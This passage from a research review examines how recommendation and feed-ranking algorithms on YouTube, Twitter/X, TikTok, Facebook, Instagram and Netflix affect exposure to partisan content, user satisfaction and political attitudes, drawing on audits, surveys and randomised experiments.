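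Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing these viewers beyond what they would have chosen, but the site could still have been supplying what they chose. Suppose 4 of the 20 videos in a sidebar are far-right, and a viewer picks a far-right one 75% of the time. A bot choosing at random would do so only 20% of the time, so it would look much more moderate than the viewer, even though every far-right video the viewer watched came from a recommendation. Chen and colleagues found that 41% of the recommendations on pages showing an extremist video led to other extremist videos, which suggests that such sidebars exist.

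A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when someone's tastes change. After bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing, far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The bots did months of viewing in two or three days, and the recommendations might change at a different rate if that viewing were spread over months.

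### Before and after 2019

YouTube began to reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos in January 2019, so the date of each study matters.

| Evidence | Period | Relative to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, comments | Up to 2018 | Before |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, recommendations | May to July 2019 | After |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, panel | January 2016 to December 2019 | Mostly before |
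| Chen and colleagues, browser extension | July to December 2020 | After |
| Haroon and colleagues, sock puppets | First version March 2022 | Almost certainly after |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, replaying bots | Early 2023 | After |

The studies here that recorded recommendations all did so after the change, and those that cover earlier years recorded only comments or page visits, so none can directly test what Tufekci wrote in 2018. Chen and colleagues cite simulations in which problematic recommendations became less common during 2019. This fits YouTube's claim of a large reduction and implies that such recommendations had been more common earlier. The best evidence against a strong effect in the earlier period is that the panel study found no drift within sessions over four years. That study measured averages, so it can't rule out that recommendations radicalised a small number of people.

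A 2022 *Systematic review* of 23 studies concluded that YouTube's recommender can lead people to problematic content. Sock puppets and simulations are well suited to showing that this can happen, and they have. Measuring how many people it happens to requires panels of real users, and in 2020 these showed that the number was small. Counting studies for and against doesn't settle the matter, because the studies measure different things.

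### Political slant on Twitter, TikTok and X

Twitter had kept a random group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) compared this group with users on the ranked feed to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. If 2% of users on the chronological feed see a party's tweets and 3% of users on the ranked feed do, ranking has amplified the party by 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than an outside audit can provide, but it doesn't explain why the ranker favoured the right. The effect may have been unintended, since a formula that rewards replies would favour whichever side drew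 more of them.

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports a lean in the same direction as Twitter's. TikTok's main feed consists of recommendations and has no chronological version for comparison, so an auditor has to compare accounts with different politics, or compare the feed with the stock of available videos. As on Twitter, the lean could have arisen without anyone intending it, if Republican videos were more numerous or held people's attention longer.

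In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to make sock puppets on X behave more like people. They ran 1,120 accounts for just over three weeks, starting on election day in November 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personalities, which the researchers based on census data and political surveys. The model read every post and decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Each account used both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The last two columns below follow from the researchers' figures.

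| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You | Share of For You feed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% | +3.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | 6.1% | −0.4 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% | +4.5 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% | +1.5 |

The average effects hid large differences between users. Ranking increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but had no clear effect on toxic posts for right-leaning accounts. It cut left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning accounts but raised right-leaning posts by more than 20% for both groups, so it was not only giving people more of their own side.

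Morosini and colleagues also changed an account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping its personality the same. This is hard to do with real people, whose behaviour varies with age. They found no reliable average effect, but 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 13, and the direction of the effects varied with personality. They treat these individual results as exploratory.

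The accounts were all new and were instructed to interact with at least one post in every five, so X may rank posts quite differently for an established user who mostly reads. X has also replaced much of its ranking code since 2024.

### How the baseline changes the result

On X, ranking amplified toxic posts most in relative terms, by 39%. In absolute terms, it added only 1.5 toxic posts per hundred, and more than three times as many political posts. Someone worried about abuse might care about the relative increase, while someone who uses X to avoid the news would care about the absolute one.

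A chronological feed also favors people who post often, so it is not a fully neutral baseline. Suppose two parties each supply 10% of the posts in a ranked feed. Party A posts more often and fills 12% of the chronological feed, while party B fills 8%. An auditor using the chronological feed as the baseline would report that ranking suppressed A by 17% and amplified B by 25%, although users of the ranked feed see the two parties equally often. If users follow equal numbers of politicians from each party, an auditor using those follows as the baseline would find no bias.

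Morosini and colleagues used the Following feed as their baseline, but only the For You feed includes posts from strangers, so the comparison combines the effect of ordering posts with the effect of drawing on a larger pool. The study's accounts also followed users picked from X's own list of suggestions, which may partly explain why right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the Following feed. If so, the 23% figure understates how much X as a whole favoured right-leaning posts.

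The YouTube bot audit compared recommendations with the user's own choices, so a recommender could pass by being slightly less partisan than a very partisan viewer. A later audit of X instead compared the feed with what users said they valued.

In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Robertson and colleagues used browser extensions to record the links Google showed volunteers, the links they clicked, and the other websites they visited around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. In both years, the volunteers' choices included more news from their own political side, and more from unreliable sources, than Google's results did. Google therefore wasn't the main source of the slant in what they read. But someone who types a partisan query influences the results before Google ranks them.

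### From exposure to belief

Because bots have no beliefs, audits that use them cannot measure whether recommendations change people's minds. More far-right videos might persuade a real person, disgust them or leave them unmoved, and the audit would produce the same numbers in each case. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study attitudes, or even what real users would have clicked on.

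Panels include people with beliefs, but if viewing and belief are linked, either could have influenced the other. Using 2018 survey answers from 851 of their participants, Chen and colleagues estimated that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative channels a week in 2020, and someone with the highest score 383 minutes. The attitudes were measured before the viewing, which suggests that people sought out videos that suited them. But these people could have been using YouTube for years before 2018, and Chen and colleagues accept that its recommendations may have helped to form those attitudes.

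Comments also can't show whether a channel changed its viewers' minds. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked 900 comments on the three groups' videos and found only five that criticised the video, so the commenters probably agreed with what they watched, but they may have agreed before they found the channel.

To measure an effect on beliefs, researchers have to change what people see and then ask them what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did this with YouTube recommendations and found limited effects, but it tested only brief exposure. On most platforms, changing the real feed requires the company's help or software that alters the page in the user's browser. Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and offer them to ordinary users. Researchers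 there could change the ranking for a random group without asking the company, but the results would describe Bluesky's users, who may differ from YouTube's.

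## Comparing feeds with what users say they value

Audits can show that ranking puts more political posts into a feed, but not whether the user is glad to see them. Clicks don't show this either, because the ranker chose those posts by predicting what the user would click. Researchers therefore ask users about their preferences.

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, because respondents give up nothing by answering and may not act as they say. The argument for surveys is that people scroll quickly and out of habit, so their answers may be more considered than their choices. Kleinberg and colleagues model users as having an impulsive and a reflective self, and in that model a survey is a way to learn what the reflective self prefers.

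### How the question shapes the answer

People can want one thing and wish they wanted another, so survey results depend on which of these people are asked about. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read various news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one recommender on each set of answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommended article, chosen by one of the two recommenders or at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders chose different articles. All rows but the first use a seven-point scale.

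| Outcome | Trained on "actually" | Trained on "ideally" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Both recommenders learned from stated preferences, but changing one word in the question changed what they recommended. The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the "actual" one was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that users would be better off with the "ideal" version, but people who think they ought to read about pensions may also think they ought to feel better afterward, so their later ratings could share the bias of the original question. Participants did admit to enjoying the "ideal" articles less, so they weren't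 simply giving the most flattering answers. The experiment also required everyone to read the recommended article, even if they had first turned it down. On a real service, the 60% who turned down the "ideal" article would have got nothing from it.

Some people also shape their answers to impress the researcher. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for an invented person. Participants chose more reliable sources than those in a feed built to maximise engagement, and considered the result more satisfying. They also included entertaining posts that suited that person. But people may be more high-minded when choosing for someone else than for themselves. The study can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because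 it excluded people who didn't have one.

### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

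Participants then rated these tweets, up to 20 each, in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged slant and hostility and said how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, so a value of 1 means the difference is as large as the typical spread of scores in the chronological feed.

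| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger at political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

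Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Users in this study nevertheless preferred the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order to those the ranker chose. The ranker did slightly better than chronological order for tweets in general, but an improvement of 0.06 is tiny for software meant to work out what each person wants to see.

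The ranked feed made readers a little happier (+0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since a company would presumably keep whichever version people enjoyed returning to. Readers gave their opinions of the other side immediately after reading each tweet, so the fall of 0.17 in those opinions may not have lasted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users.

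#### Re-ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about the two sides. A user who asks for a more pleasant feed may therefore see few tweets that challenge their views but still see tweets that insult their opponents.

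In earlier research on Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from a user's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own race or religion partly out of habit, but favour their own party on purpose. If so, asking people to reflect will correct the racial or religious bias but not the partisan one.

Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets had the same score. Milli and colleagues largely removed the drawback by breaking these ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. However, it relies on a judgement about what is good for public debate, which users had not been asked to make.

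All these feeds drew on about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform could search far more widely and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. But it would have to predict most of the answers that Milli and colleagues collected directly, so it would make more mistakes.

### Users' values and X's feed

Researchers can ask people what matters to them in life, rather than what they think of single posts, and check whether the feed reflects it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, chosen to match the national population by ethnicity, gender and party. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition,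 achievement and pleasure. Participants reported their own values, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts.

Epstein and colleagues used a browser extension to collect each person's chronological Following feed and ranked For You feed. They estimated whether a post from a followed account was more likely to reach the For You feed if it expressed a given value. They found that ranking promoted posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. Because they considered only followed accounts, their result isn't mixed up with the effect of adding strangers' posts, which complicated the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues.

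To compare these results with people's own values, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For lists without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, equality, wealth, tradition, and the feed promotes tradition most, followed by caring, equality and wealth. Three values have moved by one place and one by three, so the squared differences add up to 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

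Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values the ranker promoted was −0.150, a mild tilt against users' values. The promotion figures appear to describe the sample as a whole. If so, the correlation measures how well a person's values fit X's general tilt, rather than how X treated that person.

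The tilt was stronger for Democrats. The table gives the average correlation between users' own values and several other measures.

| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
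| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The second study was a preregistered replication, meaning the researchers had published their analysis plan beforehand. It confirmed the difference between the parties but found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans. The finding that X's ranking ran against users' values is therefore secure for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans. Both groups overestimated how well the feed suited them.

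#### Why replies may matter

Likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched people's values. Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, announced that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table shows this only for Democrats' replies. Replies made up 6.8% of the interactions Epstein and colleagues recorded, but they could still have had a large influence because the weights X published in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like.

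Suppose X's predictions are accurate on average and users interact 1,000 times in these proportions. The 68 replies contribute 918 points at 13.5 points each. The other 932 interactions contribute 466 points if they are all likes and 932 if they are all reposts. Replies would supply about half to two-thirds of the points, though they make up about one in fifteen interactions. At the August 2026 weight of 5 points per reply, their share would be about a quarter to two-fifths.

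Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranker treats the replies as signs of interest, and it shows them more such posts. The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled interactions by 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

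A simpler explanation for part of the difference might be that conservative posts attract more interaction on X from everyone. The ranker would then promote them to everyone, and they would suit Republicans better whether or not Democrats argue with them. Epstein and colleagues found that the most popular posts were closer to Republicans' values. Ziv Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that X might have more right-wing content or that partisans might react differently, but that he didn't want to speculate.

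The language model labelled posts by the values they expressed, so a calm post praising family tradition would count as a mismatch for someone who ranks tradition last. News reports nevertheless described the finding as being about "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger. Milli and colleagues' ratings are better evidence about anger, though they come from an earlier version of the feed.

#### X's reply

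Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation. According to *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), he said the model predicting replies had contributed most to the problem. He added that X had since boosted friends' posts 15-fold and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Moon reports that in July he had told users the ranker lacked data on which people follow each other, which left the replies feeling "like a battleground with people you don't recognize".

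Bier's admission is useful evidence because he knew the system from the inside and had little reason to invent a fault in it. His claim that the repair worked is weaker, because he had good reason to say so and gave no data that outsiders could check. A boost for friends is a plausible remedy, because people probably argue less with friends than with strangers. The study can't show whether he was right, because its data were almost two years old by then and X had since rewritten its ranker.

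X seems to have kept adjusting how it treats replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick gives his reading of the code X released in December 2026 and reports that posts labelled as fishing for replies may no longer get any points for the replies they receive. Mick couldn't confirm that this was in force, because one of the switches controlling it isn't public.

### Feeds that users can set themselves

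If X's ranking doesn't reflect people's values, one remedy is to let them choose which values it should promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the study of X, tested this in two experiments. In one, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values. Software then re-ranked posts from each person's For You feed by one of their top values, and the person had to tell the result apart from X's ordering. They succeeded 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They identified feeds ranked by caring in 90% of trials, but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

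In the other experiment, 250 people set the values themselves with sliders running from −1 to 1. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the software ranked posts by the sum of these ratings, weighted by the slider settings. The more sliders people moved, the harder their feed was to recognise, though this effect levelled off after the first few. People who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several did so 62% of the time.

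The experiments tested whether people could recognise such a feed, not whether they would want to read it every day, and each person used the system in a single session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that people may use the sliders to shut out values they dislike, much as Milli and colleagues' participants rejected tweets from the other side. They suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population.

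Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the users' feeds with X's order. The average Kendall's tau, a correlation based on pairs of posts, was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both feeds. They take this as a sign that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But the sliders don't account for anything else about a post, including its topic and author. Sorting the posts alphabetically would probably give a correlation near zero too, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that X's ranking fails to respect users' values.

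The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders chose settings that had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the values they reported in the questionnaire. People want their feeds to reflect their values to some extent, but someone who cares deeply about nature may use X mainly to follow football. Epstein and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a feed that doesn't show such a person what they want from one that gives them football.

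Settings also go out of date, and people forget that they exist. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people about their preferences while they watch. It then adds and removes videos and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommender. Over ten days, people who received these prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to do so unprompted. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the prompted group's feeds and 20% of the other group's. The study had only 15 participants, so the exact figures mean little, but a difference of this size suggests that a control may go unused mainly because nobody reminds people of it.

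### Whether more viewing is a gain for users

This doesn't mean that users would be better off without personalisation. Netflix sells subscriptions and has about 7,000 titles in the United States, too many for anyone to look through. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, used the viewing records of two million American users over five weeks in 2025 to estimate the effects of simpler recommenders. They define engagement as the chance that a user watches something on a given day. A more concentrated audience means a few titles take a larger share of the viewing.

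| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, an older way of matching users to titles | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

These figures come from a model, since Netflix didn't give anyone the simpler recommenders. The model has to separate the effect of a recommendation from Netflix's tendency to recommend titles people would probably have watched anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues checked it against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent for randomly chosen users, with about a million people in each group. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices. This is good evidence that personalisation increases viewing and spreads it over more titles.

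Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. They assume that people choose whatever is worth most to them at the time, so their model can't separate impulsive viewing from viewing people value. People who watch more are more likely to keep paying for Netflix. This is some evidence that they value the service, and paying monthly is more deliberate than clicking. But a subscription covers everything on Netflix, so renewing it doesn't show that the additional viewing was worthwhile.

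Suppose someone watches Netflix on 50 evenings out of 100, but would watch on only 44 if it showed everyone the same popular titles. The six extra evenings may all be a gain if the person would otherwise have searched for half an hour and given up, but some may be a loss if they would have gone to bed on time or met a friend. The viewing records would look the same either way. Netflix could learn more by showing a random group of users the same popular titles for a few months, then asking both that group and users with personalised recommendations how they felt about the time they spent watching and what they did on the evenings they didn't watch.

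## Experiments that switch ranking on or off

On several social media platforms, researchers have run experiments like the one suggested for Netflix. They give a random group of users a different feed for weeks or months, then ask all participants the same questions.

Many of these experiments concern American politics and measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

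### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Meta's researchers and outside academics changed volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds for about three months around the 2020 US presidential election. The lead academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could not block their results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of these users, the researchers moved posts lower in the feed if they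 came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The most recent paper from the project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports an experiment that hid most posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation.

The figures below on chronological feeds and reshares come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

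| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw |
|---|---|
| Newest posts first, Facebook | Political content +15%, untrustworthy sources +69%, uncivil posts −43% |
| Newest posts first, Instagram | Political content +5%, untrustworthy sources +22%, no fall in uncivil posts |
| No reshared posts, Facebook | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources −31% |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources, Facebook | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed, uncivil posts −11% |
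| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, both | Untrustworthy sources about −70% |

In the experiments published in 2023, none of these changes had a measurable effect on political attitudes, including affective polarisation. The chronological feed did make people use the platforms less. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group.

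Good and bad changes may have cancelled out, which would explain the lack of any effect on attitudes. The chronological feed on Facebook contained far fewer uncivil posts but far more posts from untrustworthy sources. But this can't explain the result of the like-minded experiment, in which both kinds of post became rarer.

The one clear effect of removing reshares was that people knew less about the news. Reshares had supplied most of the political news in their feeds, and more of that news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The proposal that Zuckerberg limited in April 2020 would have stopped Facebook from boosting posts that were likely to do well after someone reshared them. Staff were right that reshares carried a lot of unreliable material, but the change might also have deprived users of some useful news. The loss would presumably have been smaller than in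 the experiment, because removing a boost is a much milder step than removing every reshare.

#### How small an effect the researchers could detect

On a typical day, Nyhan and colleagues' comparison group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources, while the treated group saw 255, including 92. More of the replacements came from sources with no clear political leaning than from sources on the other side. The treated group also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

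The researchers measured eight political attitudes after the election, while the altered feeds were still running. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the experiment could have detected an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019.

That is very precise for an experiment on attitudes, but affective polarisation in the United States has grown slowly, by about 1.1 standard deviations over the four decades to 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year. If reducing like-minded posts for three months lowered polarisation by 0.01, the experiment would probably fail to detect it. Yet the same reduction every three months would add up to 0.04 a year, which would more than offset the average yearly rise.

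Effects may not add up like that, because people often drift back towards their earlier views after a message has shifted them. The results therefore rule out a quick and sizeable benefit from any of these changes, but we can learn little from them about what a decade of ranked feeds has done. Nyhan and colleagues add that showing people more like-minded posts might polarise them more than showing fewer would depolarise them. For ethical reasons, they tested only a decrease.

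### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that these changes altered the ranked feed in the middle of the experiment on chronological feeds, and that the published paper did not report them. Readers could conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, when part of that protection came from the temporary changes.

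Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months.

A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological share is 100, the ranked share is about 59. Suppose the emergency changes cut the ranked share by 24% and left the chronological feed alone.

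| Assumption about the emergency changes | Ranked share without them | Gap between the feeds |
|---|---|---|
| They had no effect | 59 | 41% |
| They applied from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days | 68 | 32% |
| They applied throughout | 78 | 22% |

The middle row is closest to the actual dates. On that assumption, the emergency changes account for about a fifth of the gap, and normal ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact dates of most of the 63 changes aren't public. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden part of the fall.

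*Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. The researchers had already acknowledged in their paper that another alternative to Facebook's standard ranking might have produced different results. But the criticism was about the standard ranking, which had changed during the study.

This also affects how to read the results on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed less harmful than usual, people had less to gain by leaving it, and an experiment in an ordinary year might have found that leaving helped. There is no direct evidence for this, but the experiment can't rule it out. Outside researchers could rule out such problems more easily if platforms had to register changes to their ranking, as academics register their plans for an experiment.

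### Turning X's ranking on

Meta's experiments on chronological feeds took ranking away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the reverse in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Because X offers both kinds of feed, they could run the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

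About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. They compared people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
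| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second column is.

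Too few participants is unlikely to explain why switching ranking off had no significant effect, because the group that could have switched it off had 3,759 people, three times as many as the other group's 1,206. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching it off undid this, it should have moved people by about −0.12. It moved them by +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way.

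People changed some of their views about current events, but neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation (how warmly or coldly people felt towards each party). The changes were mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

#### What the ranked feed showed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common, while posts by political activists were 27% more common. Morosini and colleagues found a similar tilt more than a year later in their audit, which used artificial accounts.

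The change in opinions could therefore have come from conservative posts, from the loss of ordinary news reporting, or from both. The experiment switched a whole ranking system, so it can't separate these causes. As with the earlier tilt on Twitter, the company may not have intended the result. Posts in the ranked feed had several times as many likes, reposts and comments, so conservative posts may have been more popular.

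### Accounts that users keep following

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed introduces people to accounts that they then choose to follow. People who later turn ranking off still see posts from those accounts in the chronological feed, and therefore still see much of the content that influenced them.

Suppose someone with a chronological feed follows 50 accounts, none run by conservative activists. They switch to a ranked feed, which shows them posts by several such activists, and they follow five. If they switch back, their chronological feed will include posts from the five accounts they found through ranking. A researcher who compared this person's two feeds at that point would conclude that ranking made little difference to how much they saw from those activists.

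The participants' feeds gave some support for this. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. The chronological feed shows only followed accounts, so the difference came from whom people had followed.

The evidence about which accounts people followed is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started with chronological feeds shared their account names, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points in following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The experiment also didn't randomly assign people to follow activists, so those who followed them may already have been changing their minds.

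Opinions may also last regardless of what the feed shows. Someone who comes to distrust the investigations of Trump in July may still distrust them in September, which would produce the same pattern as the followed accounts. Differences between the two groups of users might also produce it, since those who had picked the chronological feed were older, more educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits left the results much the same, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish to control what one sees.

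A longer experiment could separate some of these explanations. It would switch ranking on for people with chronological feeds, switch it off after two months, and, for a random half of those people, remove the accounts they had followed while it was on. If opinions moved back only in that half, the accounts were responsible.

### Fitting the results together

The experiments on Facebook and X found similar results when they switched ranking off. People kept much the same political attitudes, and affective polarisation did not change. The headline results differ because the X experiment also switched ranking on for some people, and their political attitudes did change. None of the Meta experiments tested this.

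Facebook's users had used ranked feeds for years by 2020. If ranking had influenced their views or their choice of pages and groups, three months without it might not have undone the effect. But ranking on Facebook may not have affected newcomers the way it did on X. About half the posts in the X study were political, compared with 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook, so X's ranker had far more opportunities to influence political opinions. The X results also come from one summer and an older version of the ranker.

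The X results also do not describe a typical new user, because the people who switched ranking on had earlier chosen to do without it and already had accounts and opinions. An experiment on people joining a platform for the first time would better show how ranking shapes a feed from the start.

In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and varied how politically slanted its suggestions were. They tested an increase in one-sided content, which Nyhan and colleagues had avoided testing, and still found limited effects on people's views about policy. This finding counts against the idea that a short run of slanted videos radicalises many viewers. It doesn't conflict with the X result, because a brief session gives people little time to build a lasting set of accounts to follow.

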